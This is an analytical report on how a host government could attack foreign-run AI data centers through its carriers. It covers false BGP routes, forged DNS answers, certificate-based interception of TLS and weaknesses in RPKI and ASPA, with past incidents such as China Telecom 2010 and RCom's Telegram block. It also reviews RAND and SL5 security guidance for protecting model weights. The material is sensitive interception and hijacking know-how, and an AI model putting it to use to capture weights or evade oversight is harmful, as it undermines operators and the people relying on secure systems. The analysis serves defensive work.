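# Host-state control of internet routing, DNS and certificate trust as an attack on foreign-operated AI facilities

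## The connections a foreign AI facility depends on and who controls them

A data center reaches the outside world through cables, exchange points and name servers that mostly belong to other companies. The host state licenses those companies and can usually give them orders. It can therefore attack a foreign-run data center that holds valuable AI models without sending anyone to the site. It can divert traffic, falsify the answers to name lookups, or interfere with the certificates that computers use to identify one another.

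The *operator* is the foreign company that runs the facility, and a *carrier* is a telecommunications company that transmits the facility's traffic. The *host state* is the government of the country where the facility is located, together with the carriers and regulators that government can command.

### Facilities abroad, and an example

The best-known current project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Its first 200 megawatts are expected to start in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. The Emirati technology company G42 is the builder, OpenAI and Oracle are the operators, and Cisco supplies security and connectivity, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is doing the construction, Varghese reports in *New update on Stargate UAE*.

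The list of partners includes no Emirati carrier. Fixed lines in the Emirates come directly or indirectly from e& or du. The federal government's investment fund is the largest shareholder in both, so the host state has a stake in whichever one serves the cluster.

Amazon Web Services already runs data centers in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three of the company's Middle Eastern facilities on 1 March 2026. It also lists a May 2025 Saudi agreement to build frontier AI data centers, but it names no carriers for any of these sites.

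A simplified example makes the attacks easier to follow. An American AI company, the operator, runs 200 megawatts of AI chips in a host state overseas. Its engineers, training site and name servers are in the United States. Two carriers, both licensed by the host state, bring fibre to the building. The operator has its own block of internet addresses, 203.0.113.0/24 (a range that internet standards reserve for examples), and its staff reach the facility through a gateway named admin.facility.example. Customers in the region use a second name, which ends in the host state's country code. Both names have ordinary certificates from a public certificate authority. The operator owns no cable out of the country and has delivered no cryptographic keys by hand.

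### One connection, step by step

Suppose an engineer in California wants to log in to the gateway. Her computer needs the numerical address for the gateway's name, admin.facility.example. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the distributed directory that supplies it. The computer sends a query to a resolver, a server that her employer or internet provider runs. The resolver works through the name from right to left. A root server refers it to the servers for the last part of the name, which refer it to the operator's name servers, which return the address 203.0.113.10.

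Ordinary DNS answers are unsigned. A resolver accepts the first answer that matches its query, so anyone who sees the query in transit can send a false answer ahead of the true one. The Californian lookup need not cross the host state, but lookups from inside the facility leave over a host-state carrier. When a server there looks up the address of its software supplier, for example, the query may well go to that carrier's own resolver.

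Next the packets need a route. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems. Each uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses, or *prefixes*, it can reach. Each network adds its own number to an announcement before passing it on, so a router in California ends up with several possible paths to 203.0.113.0/24. The router chooses first by its owner's commercial preference and then, usually, by path length. If another announcement covers a smaller block inside the same range, the router follows that one for those addresses, however long the path. BGP itself provides no proof that a network has any right to the addresses it announces. Whatever route they take, the packets must enter the building through one of the two licensed carriers.

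At this point the engineer's computer can reach a machine that answers at the right address. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, is meant to verify that this machine is the operator's server. It begins with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a shared secret while sending only public values. In its classic form, the client picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a*, the server picks *b* and sends *g^b*, and both compute *g^(ab)*, from which they derive their encryption keys. The arithmetic is modular, which makes it impractical to work back from *g^a* to *a*.

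This exchange alone protects only against listeners. An attacker in the middle can pick its own number *m*, share *g^(am)* with the client and *g^(bm)* with the server, and decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes. The TLS certificate, a signed statement that binds a domain name to a public key, exists to prevent this. The server sends its certificate and uses the matching private key to sign a record of the handshake, including the values exchanged. The client checks that signature and the certificate's domain name and validity dates. It also checks that the certificate leads back, through a chain of signatures, to a certificate authority (CA) whose root certificate is in the client's *trust store*, the list of roots that a device or program accepts.

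A typical trust store holds more than a hundred roots, and by default almost any of them can be used to certify almost any domain name. An attacker in the middle of a connection can therefore impersonate the facility without the operator's private key, by using a certificate for admin.facility.example from any accepted CA or by getting a new root into the client's trust store. Kazakhstan's government tried the second method with its own root certificate. Both methods work only on live connections. In the current version of TLS, the certificate key signs but does not encrypt, so a false certificate cannot decrypt traffic the attacker recorded earlier.

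### Already on the path

An *on-path attacker* controls equipment that the traffic already crosses. Any other attacker must first divert the traffic, either with a false DNS answer or with a false route, as in the 2010 China Telecom incident. A false route that spreads across the internet is hard to hide because public monitoring stations around the world record BGP announcements. An on-path attacker does not need to announce a route, so it leaves no such record.

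The host state is normally on-path for the facility's own traffic in both directions, because every fibre into the building belongs to a company it can command. The facility's second carrier protects against a cut cable but does very little against the host state, since both carriers answer to the same regulator. Traffic between California and the operator's name servers does not pass through the host state, and neither does a certificate authority's check of those name servers, so the host state would have to divert that traffic to interfere with it, as any other outsider would.

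The clearest recent documented case of a state using this position is in Moscow, where Microsoft observed a Russian group attacking foreign embassies from inside local internet providers in February 2025. Microsoft calls the group Secret Blizzard, and the US government attributes it to the FSB, a Russian security service. Windows computers routinely fetch an unencrypted page to test whether they are online. The attackers put embassy devices behind a captive portal, like the login pages hotels use, and when the test opened a browser, they redirected it to a domain they controlled. The victim probably saw a certificate error and a prompt to download a program. That program then sent a request to a genuine subdomain of the certificate company DigiCert, and the attackers used their position in the network to manipulate DNS and answer the request themselves.

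Microsoft says this is the first time it has confirmed that the group can operate at the level of the internet provider. It also infers from the scale of the operation, in cautious terms, that the group relies on SORM, Russia's lawful-intercept system. Control of the provider did not by itself let the attackers read encrypted traffic. They also needed someone at the embassy to run the program, which was disguised as antivirus software and installed root certificates. Microsoft judges that this exposed most of the victim's browsing, including some login tokens and credentials. The same trick would work poorly on the servers inside the example facility, which have no user to click on a prompt, but it would work quite well on a visiting administrator's laptop.

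### What each connection is worth to an attacker

The host state might want to do any of four things with a connection: read the content; impersonate one end or alter data on the way; only observe who talks to whom, when and how much; or cut the connection. Impersonation and alteration count as one because in both cases the receiver takes the attacker's data for the other side's. The facility has at least seven kinds of connection, and what the state would gain from each action differs considerably between them.

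| Connection | Gain from reading or impersonating | Gain from observing or cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights sent in | A copy of the model, or altered weights in service | The date of each new model; a facility stuck on an old one |
| Administrator logins | Credentials or a live session, with all the powers of that administrator | Working patterns of staff; no remote management |
| Software updates | Hostile code, if the software carries no signature of its own; otherwise an old version passed off as the newest | Hints about which software runs there; known flaws left unpatched |
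| Certificate renewal | A genuine certificate for the facility's name | Expired certificates, which clients reject |
| Hardware attestation | Secrets intended for a genuine chip | Start-up times of machines; machines that cannot obtain their keys |
| Clock synchronisation | A wrong clock inside the facility | Clocks that slowly drift |
| Customer requests | Prompts and answers, or false answers | A list of who uses the service; loss of the service |

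Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model without the operator. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts frontier models at terabyte scale and counts this as an advantage for defenders, because a thief has trouble moving such a large file out unnoticed. Size is much less of an obstacle for a host state that taps the line as the weights come in, because the operator is already transferring the file. At 10 gigabits a second, a two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to arrive, and the carrier can copy every packet, so only encryption protects the weights.

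Data centers often keep a separate network for managing machines, and IAPS also points out that stolen weights can leave over this network as well as the main one. The management network gives no protection against the host state if its traffic leaves the country over the same two carriers, though an operator might think of it as a safe fallback.

Hardware attestation is a signed report from a chip that identifies the chip and the firmware it started with. The operator can require a valid report before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. A network attacker cannot forge the chip's signature, but it may be able to relay a genuine report over its own connection and receive the key. Including the connection's identity in the signed report prevents this, because the operator can then reject the report if it arrives over a different connection.

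Other protections depend on the clock, including certificates, which have start and end dates. NTP, the usual protocol for setting clocks over the internet, has no authentication unless the operator switches it on. An attacker who can move a server's clock back may get it to accept a certificate that expired long ago, and moving the clock forward makes valid certificates fail.

### When a defence closes an attack

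A defence *closes* an attack if it stops the host state from reading the facility's traffic or impersonating either end of a connection, even when the state controls every network element in the country, including cables, routers, exchange points, resolvers and the servers for the country's own domain names. The state may also act beyond its borders as any other network can, by announcing routes or applying to a foreign certificate authority for a certificate. This definition assumes that the state does not enter the building or coerce staff.

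The test excludes observing traffic and cutting connections because nearly every defence would fail it otherwise. Encryption does not stop a carrier from counting or dropping packets, and government-ordered internet shutdowns show how readily a state can block traffic. A defence can therefore pass the test even if the host state can still cut the facility off.

The assumption about the building favors the defender. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI companies can protect trained models from theft, recounts that when the army seized power in Myanmar in 2021, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. A host state can also use the law instead of force. Brookings notes that governments may have lawful-access powers to compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations, and that even close allies have legal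 and intelligence frameworks that do not always fit American interests. Closing off a network attack therefore forces the host state to send soldiers or a court order, rather than getting what it wants quietly from a carrier's equipment room, but it does not make the facility safe from its host.

### What the guidance for AI developers assumes

RAND's study is the usual reference point for AI companies' security plans. It grades defences in five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The study lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including several network attacks. Attackers could tap cables, including those of the internet backbone, to capture weights in transit. They could also steal a certificate authority's signing power. RAND's example of this is the 2011 breach of DigiNotar, which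 exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users.

The matching countermeasure, which applies from SL2 upwards, is that companies should not transport weights over "public or unencrypted channels". An encrypted tunnel over a carrier's line probably satisfies this, because RAND lists the measure under encryption in transit. Read literally, though, it would bar the example facility from receiving weights over its carriers at all.

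RAND's most important caveat about state control of networks is that most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign nation trying to take the weights surreptitiously. It warns that companies based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil will find their weights significantly harder to secure than the discussion implies. This describes the host state's position rather well. RAND's ranking of attackers is also a problem, because it combines money, skill, staff, existing access and infrastructure into a single scale. A host state with mediocre hackers and complete control of the carriers has no obvious place on that scale. The study also covers only theft of the weights, not integrity or availability, so it almost entirely excludes altered data and severed connections. A later RAND study extends the framework to algorithmic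 insights and lists 44 attack vectors, but keeps the same ranking of attackers.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, is the most detailed successor on networks and aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability together. It mostly deals with hostile networks by avoiding them, allowing no external connections to the systems that develop and train the most sensitive models. Where two such sites must communicate, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Bulk transfers out of the enclaves that hold weights must travel on encrypted physical media. The draft also reproduces a warning from the US standards institute NIST that commercial telecommunications services may be "sources of increased risk despite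 contract security provisions".

Even so, Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance links can be secured against states at all, even with several validated encryptors in a row, and their draft asks for evidence either way. This doubt matters for the example facility because it consists almost entirely of long-distance links. It can hardly be isolated either, since it has customers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design closer to its situation, for facilities that run finished models behind data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. The design limits connectivity, keeps the software fixed and restricts physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

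All of this guidance relies on a friendly government. RAND expects that SL5 will probably require help from the national security community. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further and argues that only government has the authority and capabilities for SL5, which it ties to air-gapped facilities at secure locations. That plan is coherent for a data center in the operator's own country, but the government with authority over a site abroad is the host state's.

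## Diverting traffic by false BGP routes

The host state needs false routes only for traffic that does not already cross its carriers, such as a DNS lookup from a home in California to the operator's American name servers. The share of this traffic that a false announcement diverts depends on how routers elsewhere choose between the true and false routes.

### How a router chooses

A router uses the route for the smallest address block in its table that contains the destination address, a rule called longest prefix match. The number after the slash in a prefix is the count of fixed leading bits, so a larger number means a smaller block.

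A network compares routes by commercial preference, and then by path length, only when several neighbours offer exactly the same prefix. As Gill (2012) explains in *Characterizing Large-scale Routing Anomalies*, a network would rather send traffic to a customer, who pays for it, than to a peer, with which it exchanges traffic without payment. Routes through a provider, which the network has to pay, usually come last.

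Suppose the operator's name servers have addresses in two further example blocks, 2001:db8::/32 and 198.51.100.0/24. The operator announces both from its American network. One server has the address 2001:db8:53::1, and a carrier in the host state announces 2001:db8:53::/48, which it has no right to announce.

An American internet provider that accepts this announcement now has two entries covering the server. Its router follows the /48 because it matches 48 bits of the address rather than 32, even if the false path runs through six networks and the true one through two. The operator's /32 stays in the table and still carries traffic for the other 65,535 /48 blocks inside it, so a monitoring tool that only checks whether the /32 is up would report no problem.

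The same trick works less well against the older IPv4 addresses, because most networks discard IPv4 routes for blocks smaller than a /24, but some networks accept them. In June 2024 a Brazilian network announced a route for 1.1.1.1/32, a single address used by Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, and several networks accepted it, including at least one of the largest international carriers. More than 300 networks in 70 countries lost access to the resolver, according to Cloudflare (2024), although few users noticed.

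Against 198.51.100.0/24 the host-state carrier would therefore normally have to announce the identical block. Longest prefix match cannot separate the two routes, so each network decides by preference and path length, and the internet splits:

| Network making the choice | True route | False route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American backbone that sells service to the operator's provider | From a customer, 2 networks long | From a peer, 1 network long | True |
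| European backbone that peers with the American one and with the carrier | From a peer, 3 networks long | From a peer, 1 network long | False |
| Asian backbone that sells service to the carrier's regional partner | From a peer, 1 network long | From a customer, 2 networks long | False |
| Small Californian provider that buys only from the American backbone | From its provider, 3 networks long | Never arrives | True |

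The Californian provider never receives the false route because a network passes on only the route it has chosen to use. An engineer at home in California reaches the real name server, while a colleague in Frankfurt may not. The carrier cannot easily predict which users will be diverted, because that depends on contracts between other companies.

### Passing the traffic on

The simplest result of a hijack is an outage. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom announced YouTube's addresses to block the site in Pakistan, but the announcement spread to other countries and YouTube failed for users around the world. An attacker who wants to read or alter traffic must also deliver the packets to their real destination, which is harder than attracting them. If all of the attacker's neighbouring networks have accepted the false route, they will send back any packet it forwards to them.

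The attacker therefore needs a clean path, meaning at least one neighbour that still uses the true route. When the false announcement is only as specific as the true one, a neighbour often keeps the true route for commercial reasons, as the American backbone in the table does. Every neighbour that receives a more specific announcement tends to follow it, so the attacker has to withhold it from one of them or write that neighbour's number into the false path, since a router discards any route that already contains its own network's number.

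To impersonate a server, whether to answer a DNS query itself or to satisfy a certificate authority's check, the host state only has to receive the packets and reply. It doesn't need a clean path to the real server, so this is the easier use of a false route for a state with modest routing skills.

### The China Telecom incident of 2010

The best-studied case of interception through a state-owned carrier began at about 4am GMT on 8 April 2010, when AS 23724, a China Telecom data-center network, announced tens of thousands of prefixes that belonged to other networks. It normally announced about 40, eWeek reported. Labovitz (2010) wrote in *China Hijacks 15% of Internet Traffic?* that the incident lasted roughly 15 minutes, while press reports said 18 minutes.

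The counts of affected prefixes differ too. Toonk (2010), in *Chinese BGP hijack, putting things into perspective*, gives about 37,000, or about 11 percent of the global routing table, based on what the monitoring service BGPmon recorded in April. *Characterizing Large-scale Routing Anomalies*, the academic study by Hiran, Carlsson and Gill that Gill's article summarises, gives approximately 50,000, although the routing data it tabulates contain 43,357 distinct prefixes. Much of the difference probably comes from where the routes were observed. A monitoring station in London recorded 11,413 of the prefixes and one in Palo Alto recorded 35,957, because each station receives only the routes its neighbours have accepted.

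The incident attracted little attention until November 2010, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission described it in a report to Congress. According to the Commission, other servers adopted the false paths and sent all traffic for "about 15 percent of the Internet's destinations" through China. The press reported this as 15 percent of the world's internet traffic, a claim that Softpedia (2010) traced to Dmitri Alperovitch, a vice president at the security company McAfee.

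Labovitz, chief scientist at the network security company Arbor Networks, objected that the figure counted prefixes, not traffic. A prefix may carry an enormous amount of traffic or almost none. IT World Canada reported that he thought the figure came from dividing some 40,000 affected routes by the 340,000 in the global table, though that division gives just under 12 percent. The Commission's own wording about destinations was closer to the data, but "all traffic" was still an overstatement, because many networks had better routes and ignored the Chinese ones.

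It is uncertain how much traffic moved. Arbor's measurements, which came from networks that shared their traffic data, showed no significant increase into China Telecom that day. Johnson (2010), in *China Hijacks 15% of Web Traffic?*, relayed an estimate of 0.015 percent. An engineer in *FUD*, a discussion on the mailing list of the North American network operators' group, guessed 1 to 2 percent. Both figures are well below 15 percent. In the same discussion, Bush (2010) warned that inferring traffic from routing announcements is "highly suspect", which applies to low guesses as well as high ones unless somebody measured the traffic.

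#### How the packets reached their destinations

Some of the diverted traffic still reached its destination, which is unusual for an accident of this kind. Hiran and colleagues explain this using the example of a block of addresses belonging to the American mobile company Verizon. AT&T had two paths to the block and chose the shorter one, through China Telecom. Level 3, another American carrier, received the same false announcement but ignored it because Verizon was its paying customer and China Telecom was only a peer. China Telecom could therefore pass packets from AT&T to Level 3, which delivered them to Verizon.

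For the diverted packets to reach their destination, China Telecom's routers also had to hold different routes. If every router had used the false route, the packets would have stayed in China Telecom's network. One recorded trip from London to Verizon through China Telecom and Level 3 took 525 milliseconds, against a usual maximum of 110, according to a message in *FUD*. A user would hardly notice such a delay if it lasted 15 minutes, but an operator who measures delay continuously would.

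Hiran and colleagues estimated the scale using traceroutes, tests that list the routers along a path. They found 1,575 that crossed China Telecom on the day. Of these, 1,124 had changed course because of the incident, and 479 appeared to have passed through China Telecom and out again. The target replied in 357 of those 479. In 54 percent of the 357 cases, the network that took the traffic back had not followed the false route because it had a shorter path to the destination, and in 39 percent because the destination was behind one of its own customers. These networks kept a correct path through ordinary business rules, without an attacker arranging it.

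A broader estimate based only on routing data is less reliable. It classified 68 percent of the hijacked prefixes as possibly intercepted, but most of these depended on a single China Telecom customer that the monitoring stations covered poorly. Without that network, the share fell to 10 percent, or 4,430 prefixes. The method also identified only about two thirds of the interceptions found by traceroute.

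#### Accident or attack

The affected prefixes look more like a random slice of a routing table than a list of targets, although some belonged to the US Senate and the Department of Defense, which gave reason for suspicion. Toonk counted 10,547 American and 10,298 Chinese networks affected. China had about a tenth as many prefixes as the United States, so the share of its networks affected was roughly ten times as large.

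The size of the announced blocks also suggests a leak of existing routes. Outside Chinese networks, fewer than 1 percent of the announcements were more specific than the routes already in use. Hiran and colleagues argue that an attacker who wanted to attract as much traffic as possible would have announced smaller blocks. This is a good argument against a crude attack but a weaker one against a careful attack, because equally specific routes are also the most likely to leave open a clean path to the real destination. But a careful attacker is unlikely to have announced tens of thousands of prefixes at once.

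Hiran and colleagues conclude that an accident is likely and that technical data cannot prove intent either way. Later events give the accident theory some circumstantial support. China Telecom took part in several more large leaks up to 2019, then joined an industry routing security programme in late 2020, and no major leak involving a Chinese carrier has followed, according to *China Rolls out the ROAs* by Kentik, a network monitoring company. Kentik infers that many of the earlier incidents resulted from poor safeguards.

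"Hijack" is the right word for what happened on 8 April, as long as it isn't meant as an accusation, because AS 23724 presented itself as the origin of addresses that belonged to others. The cause was probably a leak, in which a routing table escaped from the network it was meant for. Packets from AT&T took the same path regardless of what the engineers in China intended.

### Two state-linked incidents of 2026

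On 16 June 2026 the Indian government ordered a week-long block of the messaging service Telegram, because fraudsters were using it to sell supposed medical exam papers. The Indian carrier RCom carried out the order by announcing Telegram's addresses itself and discarding the traffic it attracted. The announcements spread beyond India and disrupted the service abroad. According to *When Local Blocks Go Global* (Madory, 2026), Telegram regained its traffic by announcing smaller address blocks, until RCom began announcing those too, about nine hours into the incident.

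Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, said that the sabotage "seems intentional" and suggested a commercial motive because Meta, which owns the rival WhatsApp, has a stake in Reliance. Free Press Journal's *What Is BGP Hijacking?* points out that he had probably confused two companies, since Meta's stake is in Reliance Jio, not the insolvent RCom. Madory calls the incident "intentional, but also accidental". He takes RCom's pursuit of the smaller blocks as evidence that it meant to hijack the addresses, but thinks it probably did not mean the routes to leave India. He finds the same pattern in Myanmar in 2021, Russia in 2022, Iraq in 2023 and a later block in Brazil. Bhatia (2026), in *Telegram BGP hijack due to weird blackholing config*, found other Indian providers still announcing Telegram addresses days later, mostly to smaller networks, and suspected that the cause was an odd configuration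 for discarding traffic.

The Indian case matters for a foreign AI facility chiefly because the government could act through a licensed carrier and didn't need a secret intelligence unit. It gave an order, the carrier implemented it with false routes, and the effects reached users in other countries within hours.

The other disputed case is a route leak in Venezuela. On 2 January 2026, hours before US forces struck the country and captured Nicolás Maduro, the state-run carrier CANTV passed on routes for a Venezuelan company, Dayco Telecom, that it should not have shared. A security newsletter suggested that someone might have used the leak to collect intelligence. *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, Herdes's analysis for the network company Cloudflare, argues that a loose routing policy is the more likely cause. CANTV had leaked routes eleven times since the start of December.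 An eavesdropper would also want to attract traffic, but CANTV had repeated its own network number many times in the announced path, which made the route longer and less attractive.

Herdes adds that CANTV was already one of Dayco's providers and so had no reason to divert its traffic. This argument is weaker than the one about path length. The leaked paths reached Dayco through a different network, so at least some of Dayco's traffic could avoid CANTV, and a false route might have drawn that traffic back to CANTV. Still, frequent leaks and an unattractive path make espionage a poor explanation. *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026), published on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, argues that many, perhaps most, of the leaks that automatic systems report are short-lived by-products of routing changes.

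### Signed records of who may announce a prefix

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) supplies the proof of ownership that BGP lacks. The holder of an address block signs a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which specifies the autonomous system that may originate the block and the smallest piece of it that system may announce. The five regional registries that hand out internet addresses are at the top of the chain of signatures. Networks that perform route origin validation compare each announcement with these ROAs. They accept valid announcements and unknown ones (no ROA covers the block), and drop invalid ones (a ROA covers the block but the origin or size is wrong).

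In the example, the operator's autonomous system number is 64500. The operator signs a ROA for 2001:db8::/32 that allows no prefix longer than /32. The host-state carrier's /48 is now invalid because it comes from the wrong autonomous system and is longer than the ROA allows, so every network that validates routes will drop it.

Address holders had published ROAs for about 67 percent of all announced prefixes by late July 2026, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026), which draws on counts by the carrier Hurricane Electric. Kentik found that coverage in China, long the largest gap, rose from 4 percent to 81 percent between April and July.

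Checking lags behind signing. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that only 26.6 percent of its measurement points were behind origin validation in February 2026. The share was 61.3 percent in the North American registry's region, 35.3 percent in that of RIPE NCC, which serves Europe and the Middle East, and 13.2 percent in the Asia-Pacific region. These figures understate the benefit somewhat, because one large carrier that drops invalid routes protects many networks behind it. Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely spread beyond a third of the internet. In the Telegram case, RCom's first false route reached only 1.6 percent of Kentik's observation points, probably because Telegram had signed ROAs for all of its prefixes.

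### What origin validation misses

#### Forged origins

Origin validation checks only the last AS number in the path, and an attacker can write any number there. If the host-state carrier announces 198.51.100.0/24 with a path that ends in 64500, the operator's own number, the route matches the ROA and every validator accepts it. The forged path is one step longer than if the carrier had named itself as the origin, and the route is no more specific than the true one, so it attracts traffic from only part of the internet.

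A carelessly broad ROA makes this attack much worse. In August 2022, thieves targeted Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service that used Amazon's addresses. Amazon announced a /11 block, but its ROA allowed announcements as small as a /24. The attackers announced a single /24 with one of Amazon's AS numbers as the origin. The route was valid and the most specific, so traffic followed it wherever networks accepted it. The attackers held the route for about two and a half hours and stole roughly 235,000 dollars, according to Ipregistry. If Amazon's ROA had allowed only the blocks Amazon actually announced, the same /24 would have been invalid.

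Forged origins can affect careful network operators too. In July 2025 an attacker hijacked part of the address space of LACNIC, the Latin American registry, using a false origin number chosen to keep the route from becoming invalid. LACNIC's first sign of trouble was a user who could not send email, according to APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026).

A longer campaign against Chinese carriers shows that a monitor that checks only the origins of routes can miss hijacks. From 10 June to 7 July 2026, two networks announced 13 small blocks inside the address space of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, usually for a few minutes at a time. None of the blocks had a ROA. From 19 July, one of the two networks instead inserted itself into paths that ended in the correct Chinese origin, and on 1 August it did this for 1,294 China Mobile prefixes in a single snapshot. BGPKIT's *A 2026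 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) at first searched only for false origins and concluded that the campaign had ended in July. A search of the whole path showed that it continued until 14 October. BGPKIT's account of the mechanics does not tie the campaign to any state.

The change came just as China was signing its records. APNIC's *Beyond Origin Validation* (2026) predicts that attackers will turn to whatever nobody validates as ordinary hijacks become less rewarding. The change fits that prediction, but its timing alone cannot show why these attackers switched.

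#### Checking the path as well

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) is meant to catch forged paths. The holder of an autonomous system publishes a signed list of its providers, the networks that carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. A router can then reject a route if its path shows an unlisted network acting as that system's provider. APNIC (2026) describes how an attacker can get around this by adding one of the genuine providers to the forged path. This makes the path longer, so routers are less likely to choose it, and it fails if that provider has published its own list without the attacker on it.

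Herdes argues that ASPA would also have caught the Venezuelan leak, which origin validation could not detect because the origin was correct. But few networks use ASPA yet. The number of autonomous systems with an ASPA record rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), and Ipregistry gives 2,229 in July 2026, or 2.5 percent of the total. Far fewer networks seem to check the records than publish them. The specification, *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026), was still a draft in August.

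A foreign AI facility has an additional problem that wider adoption would not solve. The two host-state carriers are its providers, so the operator has to include them in its ASPA list. That list applies to the whole autonomous system, not to particular prefixes. If the operator uses number 64500 for both the facility and its American name servers, either carrier can announce the name servers' block with the path "carrier, 64500" and pass both checks. The operator can prevent this by giving the facility its own autonomous system number and never authorising that number to originate the American prefixes. This takes little work, but it has to be done before an attack.

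#### Carriers that do not filter

A signed record stops a false route only where networks check routes against it, and the host state can tell its own carriers not to check. The check by the first foreign network to receive the announcement then matters most. RCom's routes left India because its only transit provider and two other Indian networks accepted invalid announcements. Madory concludes that the incident would have stayed inside the country if they had rejected them.

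A network's own validation does not fully protect it either. Suppose the Californian provider drops the false /48 but buys service from a backbone that has accepted it. The provider follows the genuine /32 and sends the engineer's query to the backbone, which then follows the /48 and sends it to the host state. Li (2026) warns in *Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk* that the provider may never notice, because the false route does not appear in its own table.

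#### Registries under the host state's control

Whoever controls the signed records can use them against the address holder. In some countries, a national registry sits between the regional registry and the local networks. China's national registry, CNNIC, published most of the country's new route origin authorizations (ROAs) in 2026. By July it had also published 439 entries declaring that no network may announce a given address block.

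If the operator obtained its addresses through such a registry, the host state could order the registry to withdraw the ROA. Withdrawal alone would leave the genuine route working but unprotected, because validators would treat it as unknown. A replacement ROA naming a different origin would do more damage, because validating networks around the world would then drop the genuine route and accept the false one.

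Two incidents show how quickly this works, though no government ordered either. In January 2024 an intruder logged in to Orange España's registry account with the password "ripeadmin" and altered its records, and the company's customers lost service for hours (APNIC, *Digging into the Orange España Hack*, 2024). In March 2025 a mistaken ROA for North Korea permitted only address blocks larger than those the country announced, and many international carriers began rejecting its routes within minutes (Internet Society, *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA*).

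An operator can avoid most of this risk by using addresses it holds through a registry in its own country. The risk also varies by region. The Gulf states have no national address registries, and networks there deal directly with RIPE NCC in Amsterdam, so Abu Dhabi could not order a local registry to change the records of a facility like Stargate UAE.

### What a false route gives a state that is already on the path

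A false route extends the host state's reach to traffic between other countries. If the hijack succeeds, the state can receive lookups meant for the American name servers, connections to the operator's training site, or the requests a certificate authority sends when it checks who controls a domain. The state can do this from its existing carriers, without breaking into any machine abroad. It cannot divert traffic on links that bypass public routing, such as a private line between two of the operator's American sites.

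The state still needs a certificate that the client accepts to read a diverted TLS session, so unencrypted exchanges are better targets, and some of them are very short. The Chinese campaign's early announcements lasted a median of 5.5 minutes, long enough to answer a DNS query or a certificate authority's check. A certificate obtained this way remains usable long after the false route is gone.

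## Tampering with DNS answers and domain records

Most DNS lookups from inside the example facility cross a host-state carrier, so the state can falsify the answers without announcing any route. Suppose a server there needs to download software from updates.supplier.example and queries a resolver for the address. The state can forge a reply while the query is in transit, or order the carrier that runs the resolver to return a false address. If the state has authority over the organisation that keeps the domain's official record, it can also change that record, and then uncompromised resolvers everywhere will return the false address.

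### Forged answers on the wire

A forged reply to an ordinary DNS query has to repeat the query's 16-bit identification number and go to the port the query left from. An attacker elsewhere on the internet has to guess both before the real reply arrives, but equipment on the carrier's line can copy them because the query is unencrypted.

China's filtering system, the Great Firewall, has forged replies in this way since at least 2002. *Wallbleed* (Fan, Sippe and colleagues, 2025) describes devices at the national border that watch for queries about blocked names and send back a useless address in a reply that appears to come from the real resolver. The devices do not block the real reply, but the forged one is sent from closer to the client, so it arrives first and the client accepts it.

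In *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (2021), Hoang, Niaki and colleagues tested 534 million domain names over nine months of 2020 and found that 311,000 triggered forged replies. When they looked up censored names from a machine in China, the forgery succeeded more than 99.9 percent of the time. In August 2023, Fan and colleagues sent a specially built query from an American university to the entire IPv4 internet and received forged replies for 242 million addresses in 381 networks. They tested for only one of at least three kinds of injection device.

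The devices inspect traffic entering China as well as leaving it, so the false answers spread abroad. If a domain's name servers are in China, queries from foreign resolvers must pass the devices. Hoang and colleagues found false records for 77,000 domains in the caches of public resolvers, including those of Google and Cloudflare. One Chinese government licensing site worked normally inside China, but visitors from abroad landed on a Facebook error page, because the Great Firewall often returns addresses that belong to American companies. The false answers can also affect people who aren't trying to reach Chinese sites. In 2021 users in Mexico could not reach a WhatsApp domain because their queries had gone to root servers in China.

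The same thing could happen to facility.xx, the example facility's second name, which is under the host state's country code. If the name servers for facility.xx are in the host state, a customer in Frankfurt who uses Google's resolver can still receive a forged address.

Hoang and colleagues propose that clients wait a fraction of a second for all replies to arrive and discard any that contain a known false address. This picked out the true answer in 99.8 percent of about a billion poisoned lookups. I doubt it would work against a host state targeting one facility. The method relies on the Great Firewall letting the true reply through and reusing a pool of about 1,800 false IPv4 addresses. A carrier with equipment directly in the traffic's path can drop the true reply and use a new false address.

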